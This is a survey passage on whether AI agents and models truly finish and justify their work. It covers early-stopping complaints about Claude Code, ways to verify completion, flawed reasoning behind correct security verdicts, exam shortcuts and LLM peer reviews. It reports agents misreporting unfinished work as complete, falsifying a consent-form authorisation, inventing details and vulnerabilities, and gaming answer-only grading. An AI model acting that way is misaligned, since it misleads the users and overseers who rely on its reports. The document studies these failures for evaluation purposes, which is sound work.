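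### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

The best-known dispute about agents that give up too soon concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quoted a GitHub user who wrote in spring 2026 that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to that director, Stella Laurenzo. According to Fortune (2026), several other heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

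The complaint was based on logs. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted a long version of the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the text from 6,852 session files, which cover four software projects from 30 January to 1 April. The analysis relies mainly on three measures.

The first is the number of files the agent read per edit, which fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in mid-March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

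The second is the length of the model's thinking. From early March, Claude Code increasingly hid the thinking text, so the analysis estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks with both a signature and visible text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median length of thinking fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March, when all the thinking text was hidden.

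The third measure comes from a script that caught early stops. Whenever Claude tried to end its turn, the script searched the last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent Claude an instruction to keep working, at most once per turn to avoid an endless loop. The analysis reports 173 blocks in the 17 days after 8 March and none before.

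Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News that hiding the thinking changed only the display. He said anyone who analysed the stored transcripts would find no thinking in them and might wrongly conclude that the model had done none. But he also named two real changes. On 9 February, when the Opus 4.6 model launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think, and in early March it lowered the default effort to medium.

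Cherny's objection defeats the claim that hiding the text made the model worse, but it can't explain the estimated fall in late February, when all the thinking was still visible. The estimate has other weaknesses, though. Cherny says that hiding the text saves the time needed to summarise it, so the visible text was probably always a summary, and its length is an uncertain guide to the length of the full reasoning. After 12 March there was also no visible text to check the signatures against.

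In a later comment, bcherny reported on five transcripts from another user, who had kept the effort setting on high throughout. Claude had invented details, including a version number and a list of software packages, in turns where it had done no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected that the model was allocating too little thinking to some turns, and suggested a setting that keeps the amount constant. One user replied that this helped enormously, but another said the results were just as poor.

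In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default effort from high to medium, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old thinking once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of its reasons. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
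- On 16 April it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The dates fit the logs poorly. The third change came after the logs end, and the second only a few days before. The weekly figures put most of the fall in reading before even the first change:

| Week beginning (2026) | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code that week |
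|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6, which decides how long to think |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; hiding of thinking begins |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |

According to the logs, the agent read much less before editing on these projects. That measure comes from recorded tool calls, so hidden thinking cannot distort it. The cause can't be determined from the logs, partly because the new model and its new way of thinking arrived together in February, shortly before a large part of the drop. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The baseline is thin as well, since the percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and almost 15,000 in the bad one. The ratio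 had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 before the new model appeared.

The counts from the script are weaker evidence. Its author added each phrase after an incident, so the absence of blocks before 8 March may only mean that the script was not yet running. The total of 173 also does not match the analysis's breakdowns, which add up to 149 by category and 176 by day. Of the 149 blocks counted by category, only 22 were plain attempts to stop or excuses about a long session. Another 40 were requests for permission to continue, and 73 were cases where Claude denied responsibility for a fault. Some of those denials may have been true, as one Hacker News user pointed out about his own projects.

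A script like this, used as a detector, misses any agent that stops without using one of the phrases it looks for. It would have missed most of the AutoLab agents, because they said the work was complete.

### Checking the end state

A safer method is to check the outcomes with a program and ignore what the agent says. Before the run, someone writes each required outcome as a condition the program can test. When the agent stops, the program inspects the records and lists any unmet conditions. For the walker, it might look for an order in the supplier's system and a prescription that supports it. Vasudevan and colleagues grade all their runs this way, without an LLM judge.

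Checking only outcomes does not show how the agent reached them. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a rule on the way, so Vasudevan and colleagues also check each action as it happens. In one case about a mobility scooter, the agent put a false authorisation on the patient's consent form in all 16 runs that achieved every outcome.

The conditions can also be faulty. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 checks in their own published software that could pass bad work. Many faulty checks pass when what they should inspect is missing. For example, "every server in the scan results has the update" is true when the scan results are empty. Other checks rely on a value that the agent supplied itself. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 outputs deliberately damaged in familiar ways, but they accepted 23.3% of outputs with new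 kinds of damage.

Many tasks have no end state that a program can test. For example, nobody can specify in advance how far an attacker got into a network. The usual substitute is an LLM judge that reads the record of the run. Advani found that confident closing language easily misleads these judges. Across five judges and five ways of prompting them, the AUROC on customer-service tasks was never above 0.65. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on the same tasks and 0.95 on coding tasks. The classifier learns the wording that goes with failure in one setting, so it needs new labelled examples for each new kind of task, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs to examine first.

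A judge finds more failures if it can open the files. In the AutoResearch study, a judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures that experts had marked in 50 runs. One that could also inspect the code, logs and data found 80.7%. The second judge also worked through a detailed checklist, so file access may not account for the whole gain.

### Listing what is still open

If nobody has written down the requirements, the agent can write them down before starting. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for sales teams that does this. The system turns the request into an outline of specific questions before searching for anything, because early search results might bias the outline towards whatever is easy to find. It checks the outline for gaps in a second pass, then divides the questions into research steps. After each batch of steps,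 it compares the findings with the outline and adds steps where something is missing.

The researchers tested the system on ten customer accounts with a checklist of 124 questions. Using GPT-4.1 and public web search, it scored 3.99 for coverage, compared with 3.53 for OpenAI's own research product and 1.44 for GPT-4.1 with only a search tool. The advantage was smaller with a stronger model. On a public benchmark of research reports, the system raised GPT-5.1's average score only from 51.51 to 53.40.

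Comparing against the outline can't reveal a requirement that the outline lacks. In the invented break-in, the agent could have stopped at the laptop if the outline had no question about passwords or servers.

### Comparing progress with the unused budget

An agent that stops after meeting few of its goals and using little of its budget is worth checking. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu and colleagues counted a run as an early stop if the agent had met less than a quarter of its goals and had more than half of its tool calls left. This rule requires a reliable count of goals, and it misses agents that stop just short of the end. In 656 of their 5,250 runs, the agent met at least three quarters of its goals but left the rest unfinished.

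Where a task has a score instead of a list of goals, Zheng and colleagues measure headroom, the gap between a run's best score so far and a reference level. They take the reference from other models' results on the same task. In their model, another step of work is worthwhile if

π(x) × μ(g) > c

Here π(x) is the chance of a new best score after a time x without one, μ(g) is the expected size of the improvement given headroom g, and c is the expected gain needed to justify the step. Suppose c is 0.5 points and the step has an 8% chance of success. If a success would improve the score by 15 points on average, the expected gain is 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 points, so the agent should continue. If the average improvement is only 2 points, the expected gain is 0.16 points, and the agent should stop.

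Two AutoLab runs by the same model had each used 35% of the budget and had gone about equally long without improvement. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7 more, and the run with 91 gained 1.0. A rule that stops any run after a long period without improvement would have ended both.

A controller based on headroom scored 5.9 points more on AutoLab than the best simpler rules, using half a budget on average. It helped little with the models that stop early, because it mainly ends runs that have gone on too long. For those models, it worked better to start a fresh run whenever the agent quit and keep the best result, which added 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures come from recombining recorded runs. The study didn't test telling a stopped agent to continue, so the effect of doing that is unknown. Estimating headroom also requires earlier results on the same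 task, which a one-off investigation doesn't have.

### Tying the stop to evidence

The remaining approach is to set criteria that the agent must meet before it stops. In *Don't Stop Early*, each agent begins a research step by writing down what it must find. To describe a customer's organisation, for instance, it may need the relevant teams, the main roles, who reports to whom and who makes decisions. It then searches, checks the results against these criteria, and repeats until it judges that they are met. Choubey and colleagues credit the criteria with much of the improvement. But the agent both writes the criteria and decides whether it has met them, so it can set criteria that are too easy.

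*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) takes the second decision away from the agent. The agent may report completion only with a certificate that links every required claim to a recorded tool result, and a program recalculates each claimed value from that record. For example, if an agent says that 36 hours of logs are missing, the program has to get 36 from the log data. In tests on 48 artificial tasks with planted faults, this method allowed none of 288 unsafe completions, while a critic without such certificates allowed 252.

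But blocking a bad stop doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the work. In a later test with complete runs, agents using the method recovered in 18 of 66 cases, and 17 of those reached a supported finish. Liu also notes that a certificate shows only that the record supports the answer. If the log search skipped a server, the program will confirm a wrong figure.

Rules about when to stop seem to need enforcement by the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues put a stopping rule in their search agents' prompt, but the agents only partly followed it. With a broken search tool, every model did better when the software forced it to answer after five useless results in a row.

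## Can a correct security verdict rest on the wrong reasons?

Even an agent that finishes its work can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Researchers have studied this closely in software security, where a known vulnerability usually comes with a patch that shows what was wrong with the code. A model can also reach a correct exam answer by an invalid method, but a wrong explanation in a vulnerability report sends whoever acts on it to the wrong line of code.

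### What a vulnerability report has to contain

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A useful report on one contains a verdict (whether the code is vulnerable), a root cause (which operation is faulty and why) and a trigger (how an attacker could set the flaw off). Developers need the root cause to repair the code, and the trigger to test the repair and judge how urgent it is.

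Lu and colleagues give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a C function named get_conn_text, a call to strncpy, which copies text, can read past the end of its source data. The model correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but attributed the flaw to a later sprintf call that writes formatted text without checking the available space. It described the faulty strncpy call as a partial protection against overflows and as "good practice". A developer who trusted this explanation would probably rewrite the sprintf call, mark the problem as solved and leave the real flaw in place.

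### How often the reasons are wrong

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 228 code samples, made up of 114 known vulnerabilities and the patched version of each. The models were GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model answered once with a basic prompt, which gave only the code and its context, and once with a guided prompt, which also named a type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 then judged each stated root cause, as described earlier.

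Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with flawed reasoning. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the guided one.

However, the 2,394 correct verdicts were only 52.5% of all answers. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have got about 50% right. Even Grok 4 got only 128 of 228 right with the basic prompt. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which rarely come with the right explanation. All ten models also date from 2025 or earlier, so 30.3% is a poor estimate for a current model that can do the task.

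Counting these answers as failures can lower a model's score considerably. Suppose a model examines 100 vulnerable functions and 100 patched ones, and flags 80 of the vulnerable ones and 40 of the patched ones. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

which gives 160 / (160 + 40 + 20), or 0.73. Now suppose that 30 of the 80 correct flags blame the wrong cause. Lu and colleagues count these as misses, which leaves 50 hits and 50 misses, and F1 falls to 100 / (100 + 40 + 50), or 0.53.

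In their study, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for verdicts alone, but about 29% to 50% when the cause also had to be right. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but correctly explained fewer than 10%. The scoring is more lenient on patched code, where wrongly flagging a function still counts as correct if the model's explanation shows that it understood the patch.

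The researchers identified 12 types of error in a sample of the flawed explanations, then had GPT-5 sort all 2,846 flawed explanations into those types. Most errors came from misreading what the code does or drawing faulty conclusions. For example, a model might lose track of which branch runs, or argue that an operation is dangerous while ignoring a check that makes it safe. Models invented variables or functions less often. Errors tended to occur together, because a later step can rely on a misread branch.

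*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a slightly different pattern in a pilot study of deepseek-chat on 30 pairs of functions. The model's statements about individual parts of the code were nearly always right. Its mistakes were in what it overlooked and how it weighed the rest. Checking each statement against the code would miss most of these mistakes.

### Comparing the cause with an expert's

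The most direct way to find flawed reasoning is to compare the cause a model gives for a vulnerability with the cause an expert identified. This works only when somebody already knows the cause, so it can help a company choose a model but can't check a report on a vulnerability that nobody has studied yet.

The reference answers also take a lot of work. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 draft each cause from the patch, the bug report and the developers' discussions. Two researchers independently worked out the causes in 100 cases without seeing the drafts, and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. Those 100 cases make up most of the test set. The other 14 came from 94 cases with conflicting evidence, of which the researchers discarded 80. The test therefore mostly leaves out vulnerabilities whose cause is hard to establish, and models might do worse on those.

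A mismatch can also cause a correct explanation to be marked wrong. If the code contains two real flaws and the model correctly explains the one the reference leaves out, its answer counts as a failure.

### Testing the patched version as well

A model that understands a flaw should flag the vulnerable version of a function and clear the patched one. Testing this requires a patch but no written explanation from an expert.

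Lu and colleagues combined it with their check of the causes. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. This result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that models fail to understand the patch more than 70% of the time when they identify a vulnerability. Suppose a model explains the vulnerable version correctly in 40 of 100 pairs and both versions in 25. It then fails on the patch in 15 of the 40 pairs where it understood the flaw, or 37.5%.

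A vulnerability detector's score depends heavily on the safe code used to test it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five small open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, to detect vulnerable code. The models' F1 scores were 78% to 84% when the safe examples were unrelated functions. The same models, tested on vulnerable functions and their patched versions, flagged 97% to 98% of the vulnerable functions but also 94% to 95% of the patched ones.

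The models' F1 scores on this harder test were about 72% to 73%. A program that called every function vulnerable would also have scored about 73%, because the test set contained more vulnerable functions than patched ones. Training the models to write out their reasoning cut the false alarm rate to between 40% and 65%, but the models also missed more real flaws, finding only 46% to 69% of them.

Newer and larger models also often misjudge such pairs. For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, two security experts reviewed answers from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B on 64 pairs with a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. The models labeled both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was 46% to 60%. The models had only a fragment of each project, so they may have lacked some of the information they needed.

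A patched function can also contain another flaw, so a model that flags the function may be right. A model could also pass the test by remembering a well-known patch from its training data, without working out why the patch was necessary.

### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

Renaming a variable or adding lines that never run leaves a flaw unchanged. If a model's explanation gets worse after such an edit, it probably depended on how the code looked.

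Lu and colleagues tested this on 100 short programs from Juliet, a public collection of artificial programs with known flaws. They removed comments and names that revealed the flaw, then applied 26 kinds of rewriting that preserve the programs' behaviour. The table shows the F1 score for reasoning, in percent, before and after the rewriting.

| Model | Basic prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
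| Average of ten models | 53.5 → 26.8 | 62.0 → 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 → 22.9 | 96.0 → 80.0 |
| Grok 4 | 69.2 → 23.6 | 92.8 → 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 → 24.1 | 51.5 → 57.8 |

Naming the type of flaw made the models' reasoning much more stable. Claude Sonnet 4 even improved, apparently because it detected that someone had altered the code.

Huang and colleagues found smaller drops in their five models. Scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models trained without written reasoning and by little more than one point for those trained with it. The second group's scores started lower, which left less room to fall.

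Shallow reasoning may not explain the whole drop in the Juliet test. Added lines make a program longer and harder to follow, so a careful human would probably make more mistakes too. The models may also have seen the original programs during training, since Juliet is public.

Unlike the previous two methods, this one could be used on a new report. A security team could rewrite the code, ask the model again and see whether it names the same cause. If the cause changed, the team would have reason to be suspicious, but the model might make the same mistake twice, so a matching answer could still be wrong. The team would also have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the program's behaviour. Lu and colleagues had to correct five of their 100 rewritten programs after they failed such checks.

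### Checking the reasoning against the code

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* introduces VERA, a tool that compares a model's explanation with the code without needing to know the right answer. The paper's main example is a function that removes an entry from a cache, releases the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log. Writing the name to the log is the flaw, because the name is in memory the program has already released.

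A model correctly reported a use-after-free flaw but placed it too early. Its explanation identified a call to cache_remove as the point where the memory was released. An outdated comment next to the call suggested this, but cache_remove only deleted a key from an index. An LLM judge was misled by the same comment and accepted the explanation.

VERA has the model fill in a structured record that lists the relevant variables and operations, traces each change of state (such as from allocated to freed), identifies the safety rules the code breaks, and gives a verdict. In the example, the record has to include the claim that cache_remove frees the entry. A program can then search the code for that operation and report that it isn't there. It can also report that the record omits the real release and the line that writes to the log.

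Eight checks cover different kinds of mistake. The researchers tested them by planting errors in records, such as a deleted step or a reversed verdict. The table gives the range of results across five types of flaw and, for the two checks that rely on a language model, across three judge models.

| What VERA checks | Planted errors found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations match the code | 53–68% | 0% |
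| No unsupported assumptions (language model) | 20–100% | 0–14% |
| Every execution path cited is in the record | 100% | 0% |
| No reliance on code that never runs | 44–91% | 0% |
| No operations missing from the trace | 59–71% | 0% |
| Changes of state are correct | 100% | 1–5% |
| Different names for the same memory tracked (language model) | 17–100% | 1–25% |
| Verdict agrees with the reasoning | 100% | 0–2% |

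The program-based checks rarely raise false alarms, but several of them miss many errors. A record that passes may still contain a mistake.

The researchers then ran VERA on records from six models: Qwen 3.8 27B, GLM-5.3 Flash, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5. Records with correct verdicts had about as many errors as records with wrong ones. For example, 39% of each group had a faulty change of state. The verdict conflicted with the reasoning in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones. Some of these errors may come from the unfamiliar format, since a model can analyze a flaw correctly and still fill in the record badly.

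An ordinary LLM judge found nothing wrong in 87% of the cases where VERA's program-based checks found an error. This comparison assumes VERA was always right. The judge read ordinary written explanations while VERA read the structured records, so the different inputs may explain part of the disagreement.

The paper's abstract also states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but its manual review doesn't support that figure. The closest result is that 61% of the outside facts cited by Claude Sonnet 5 were wrong. It cited outside facts in 44% of its answers, while the other three models almost never did. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of answers contained claims that nobody could check from the code provided.

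VERA covers only certain memory and resource flaws in C and C++, and it doesn't establish whether a vulnerability exists. It would be most useful for deciding which reports a person should examine first.

DAGVUL, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, trains a model to write reasoning in which every step names the earlier steps it depends on. The chain starts from facts in the code, such as the size of a buffer, and ends by concluding either that an attacker can exploit a flaw or that a check prevents it. During training, the model earns one reward for completing the chain and another for reaching a conclusion that matches the reference.

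On 114 samples with the basic prompt, DAGVUL raised the reasoning F1 of Qwen3-8B from 53.9% to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 53.5% to 91.7%, but recall rose only from 54.4% to 57.9%, so the trained model still missed or wrongly explained over 40% of the vulnerabilities. A complete reasoning chain can also start from a misread fact.

Giving a model access to more code may help at least as much. In an exploratory test, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex were able to look through the rest of each project. They scored 78.5% and 81.4% with the basic prompt and no special training. Some of the flawed reasoning in the other experiments may therefore come from showing models a function without the surrounding code.

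### When a tool supplies the wrong reason

Many security teams also give models the output of static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. A model may then take its reasons from that output. In October 2026, Liu and Gao measured how models respond when this output is false.

The researchers wrote their own analyser and used it on 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. They left some of its notes true and made others false. A false assurance described a safety check that the code lacked. For example, one listed line 12 as checking a number, when it only ended the function. A false alarm described a check as missing when it was there. The study covered eleven configurations of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-max.

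True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance. The harm from false assurances was larger. With true notes, deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions, but with false assurances about the same operations it recognised 64%. Of seven models tested later, four lost 13 to 19 points.

False alarms instead raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, because they made the model look for a check, which it found. They never significantly lowered any model's accuracy.

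Liu and Gao summarise the difference as

A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm

Each Δ is how much a false note raises the share of verdicts that agree with it, compared with true notes about the same operations. For deepseek-chat, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions by 0.11, and false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on patched functions by 0.12. A is therefore 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. A averaged 0.16 across the seven later models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

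Telling the models to be careful did not reliably solve this. The best instruction added 18 points on one set of functions but failed on another. Checking each note in a separate request and then showing the model which notes were false worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could have been due to chance.

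The study didn't include models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the seven later models ran with their reasoning switched off. It also tested functions in isolation, so an agent that can open other files might catch more of the false assurances.

### What happened to the bug reports sent to curl

In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, describes the AI-written security reports its maintainers received. The reports were long and elaborate, with invented vulnerabilities and made-up function names. Some flagged code merely because it used a common C function such as strcpy. Volunteers had to check every claim by hand.

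In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports sent to curl were real vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *The pressure* and related posts, the share fell below 5% in 2025, and the project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

From about March, the reports became much better. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most were detailed. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, says that the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities was again 15% to 16%, and that nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. If both the volume and the share are right, people were finding real vulnerabilities at least six times as fast as in 2025.

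In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the empty reports had been gone since the spring and that many reports now included working code to reproduce the problem. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some of the worst reports, so better models don't explain all of the improvement. But ending the rewards can't explain why people found so many more real vulnerabilities.

Maintainers have also reviewed three AI-assisted scans of curl's code. The first used Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which examined 178,000 lines (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The breakdown of its findings comes from SecurityWeek. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the second, presumably using OpenAI's models, according to Stenberg (2026, *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). The third came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects.

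| Scan (2026) | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 3 documented behaviours, 1 ordinary bug |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 at the time | Issues of varying severity |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely backwards |

In the November scan, 41 of the 45 findings were real faults in the code, but only five were vulnerabilities. The model had usually found a real fault and then overstated what an attacker could do with it. This mistake differs from the one in the strncpy example, where the model gave the wrong cause for a correct verdict. It also does less harm, because the developers still learn about a real bug.

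None of these counts shows how many vulnerabilities a scan missed. Mythos found one in curl in May. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22, including one of high severity, and by November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. Some may be in code written after the May scan, but it seems unlikely that all are.

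## Why do superficial answers score well in exams, reviews and reports?

Outside software security, graders rarely have anything like a patch to check an answer's reasoning against. Science and mathematics tests for models usually compare the final answer with a key and ignore how the model got there. Essays, peer reviews and research reports have no key, so the grader has to judge the text itself, and length and polish are easier to see than a gap in the argument. Models now write and grade many of these texts.

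### Right answers by invalid shortcuts

Suppose an exam asks which thallium salt is 81% metal by mass. A careful chemist would calculate the percentage for each plausible salt and get 81% for the sulfate, 87% for the carbonate and 77% for the nitrate. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) describes a model that recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fitted, and never calculated the others.

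The researchers call this solution hacking. To identify it, they ask whether the shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it bypasses the skill that the problem tests, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that one candidate fits some of the conditions. Trying out values, for example, is legitimate if the search covers every possibility, but not if the model stops at the first value that fits. Other shortcuts include asserting a formula from memory and extending a pattern from a few cases.

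Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The researchers used some of these labels to tune the instructions for three judge models, which then voted on thousands of other solutions. The panel of models agreed with the experts about 75% of the time.

It found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Weak models such as GPT-4.1 raised the two higher rates, but the strongest models from each family still showed an increase across the three sets, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

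The next table covers competition and HLE problems together, and all its figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers reached by a shortcut | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
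| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers but ranks third when solutions that use shortcuts don't count as correct. Gemini's low shortcut rate calls for some caution because Gemini was one of the three judges and did not judge its own solutions, so they were flagged only if both other judges agreed.

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. This argument works only where shortcuts are common, since at those error rates false alarms would outnumber misses whenever the true rate was below about 30%. A separate correction based on the expert labels raised the estimates for the three strongest models, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. But that correction covers all the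 models' solutions, and the estimated shares of shortcuts among correct answers have no such check. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would agree.

The researchers suspect that training encourages shortcuts, because a model rewarded only for its final answer always does better by guessing and checking than by giving up. They have not tested this, and the evidence from successive models is mixed. The shortcut rate fell from 50.3% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% in Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8.

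### What happens when shortcuts are blocked

In the same study, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were told not to use shortcuts and could decline a problem they couldn't solve properly. The table shows the results, in percent, for four versions of this instruction on competition and HLE problems.

| Instruction | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.5 | 34.7 | 0 |
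| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Prove that the answer is the only one | 37.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Grading rule, with exhaustive search allowed where appropriate | 39.8 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Name the method first, then label every step as derived or guessed | 33.3 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

If the models had been able to derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts, the third column should have risen. It rose from 51.9% to 56.2% on competition mathematics with one of the instructions, but hardly changed over the whole set, so the models mostly had no sound method for solving the hardest problems.

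The strictest instruction also lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, 3.4 of which came from answers that the panel had counted as sound. The grading rule lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, none of which came from sound answers.

### When a right answer is enough

For some purposes the method doesn't matter. Someone who needs a number wants the right number, and a strong model's shortcuts can be as reliable as its other work. Going by the published rates, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about 43% of the solutions where it took a shortcut and 42% of the rest. (For GPT-4.1, the figures were 7% and 14%.)

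One of the study's examples supports this objection. A problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six primes to get the given number is enough to prove the answer correct. The solution should therefore pass under the researchers' own third question.

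Other questions only test memory. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of the answers to general-knowledge questions in HLE, which are meant to be answered from memory. The researchers advise against using the audit on such subjects.

A right answer is therefore enough if somebody can check it easily, or if the score only has to predict results on similar questions. But right answers don't show that the model can work out things nobody knows yet. The model that recalled thallium sulfate, for example, might have had no method for an unfamiliar compound.

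### How model-written peer reviews compare with human ones

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares model and human reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The conference selected 100 of the papers for talks and 100 for posters, and rejected the other 100. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper.

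All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated the talks above the posters. Human reviewers did, with median ratings of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because each human figure averages several reviewers' ratings, while each model gave one rating from six possible values. The conference also uses the human ratings to choose the talks, so those ratings ought to match its choices.

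The written criticisms overlapped, but the models wrote more often that a paper lacked comparisons with competing methods, and the humans more often raised the cost of computing. The study did not check whether the individual criticisms were right.

A larger study, *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026), compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 papers with reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model. Of the weaknesses that humans raised, 45.1% concerned a paper's ideas, contribution or limits, compared with 37.9% of Gemma's, which dealt more with procedure. Gemma more often gave a reason for its criticism. Its questions more often asked authors to explain a mechanism or connect several parts of the paper, while human questions more often suggested a concrete improvement.

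The researchers then gave Gemma a prompt that stressed what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, the share of weaknesses about ideas, contribution or limits rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, still below the human 44.6%. A five-point score for how fully each criticism was argued rose from 1.77 to 2.96, far above the human 1.58. So the prompt mostly changed the form of the reviews. However, Gemma also did the labelling, and it agreed poorly with a human check on whether a criticism was reasoned (a kappa of 0.31). Most of the differences between human reviews and those from the ordinary prompt reappeared when another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote or labelled the reviews.

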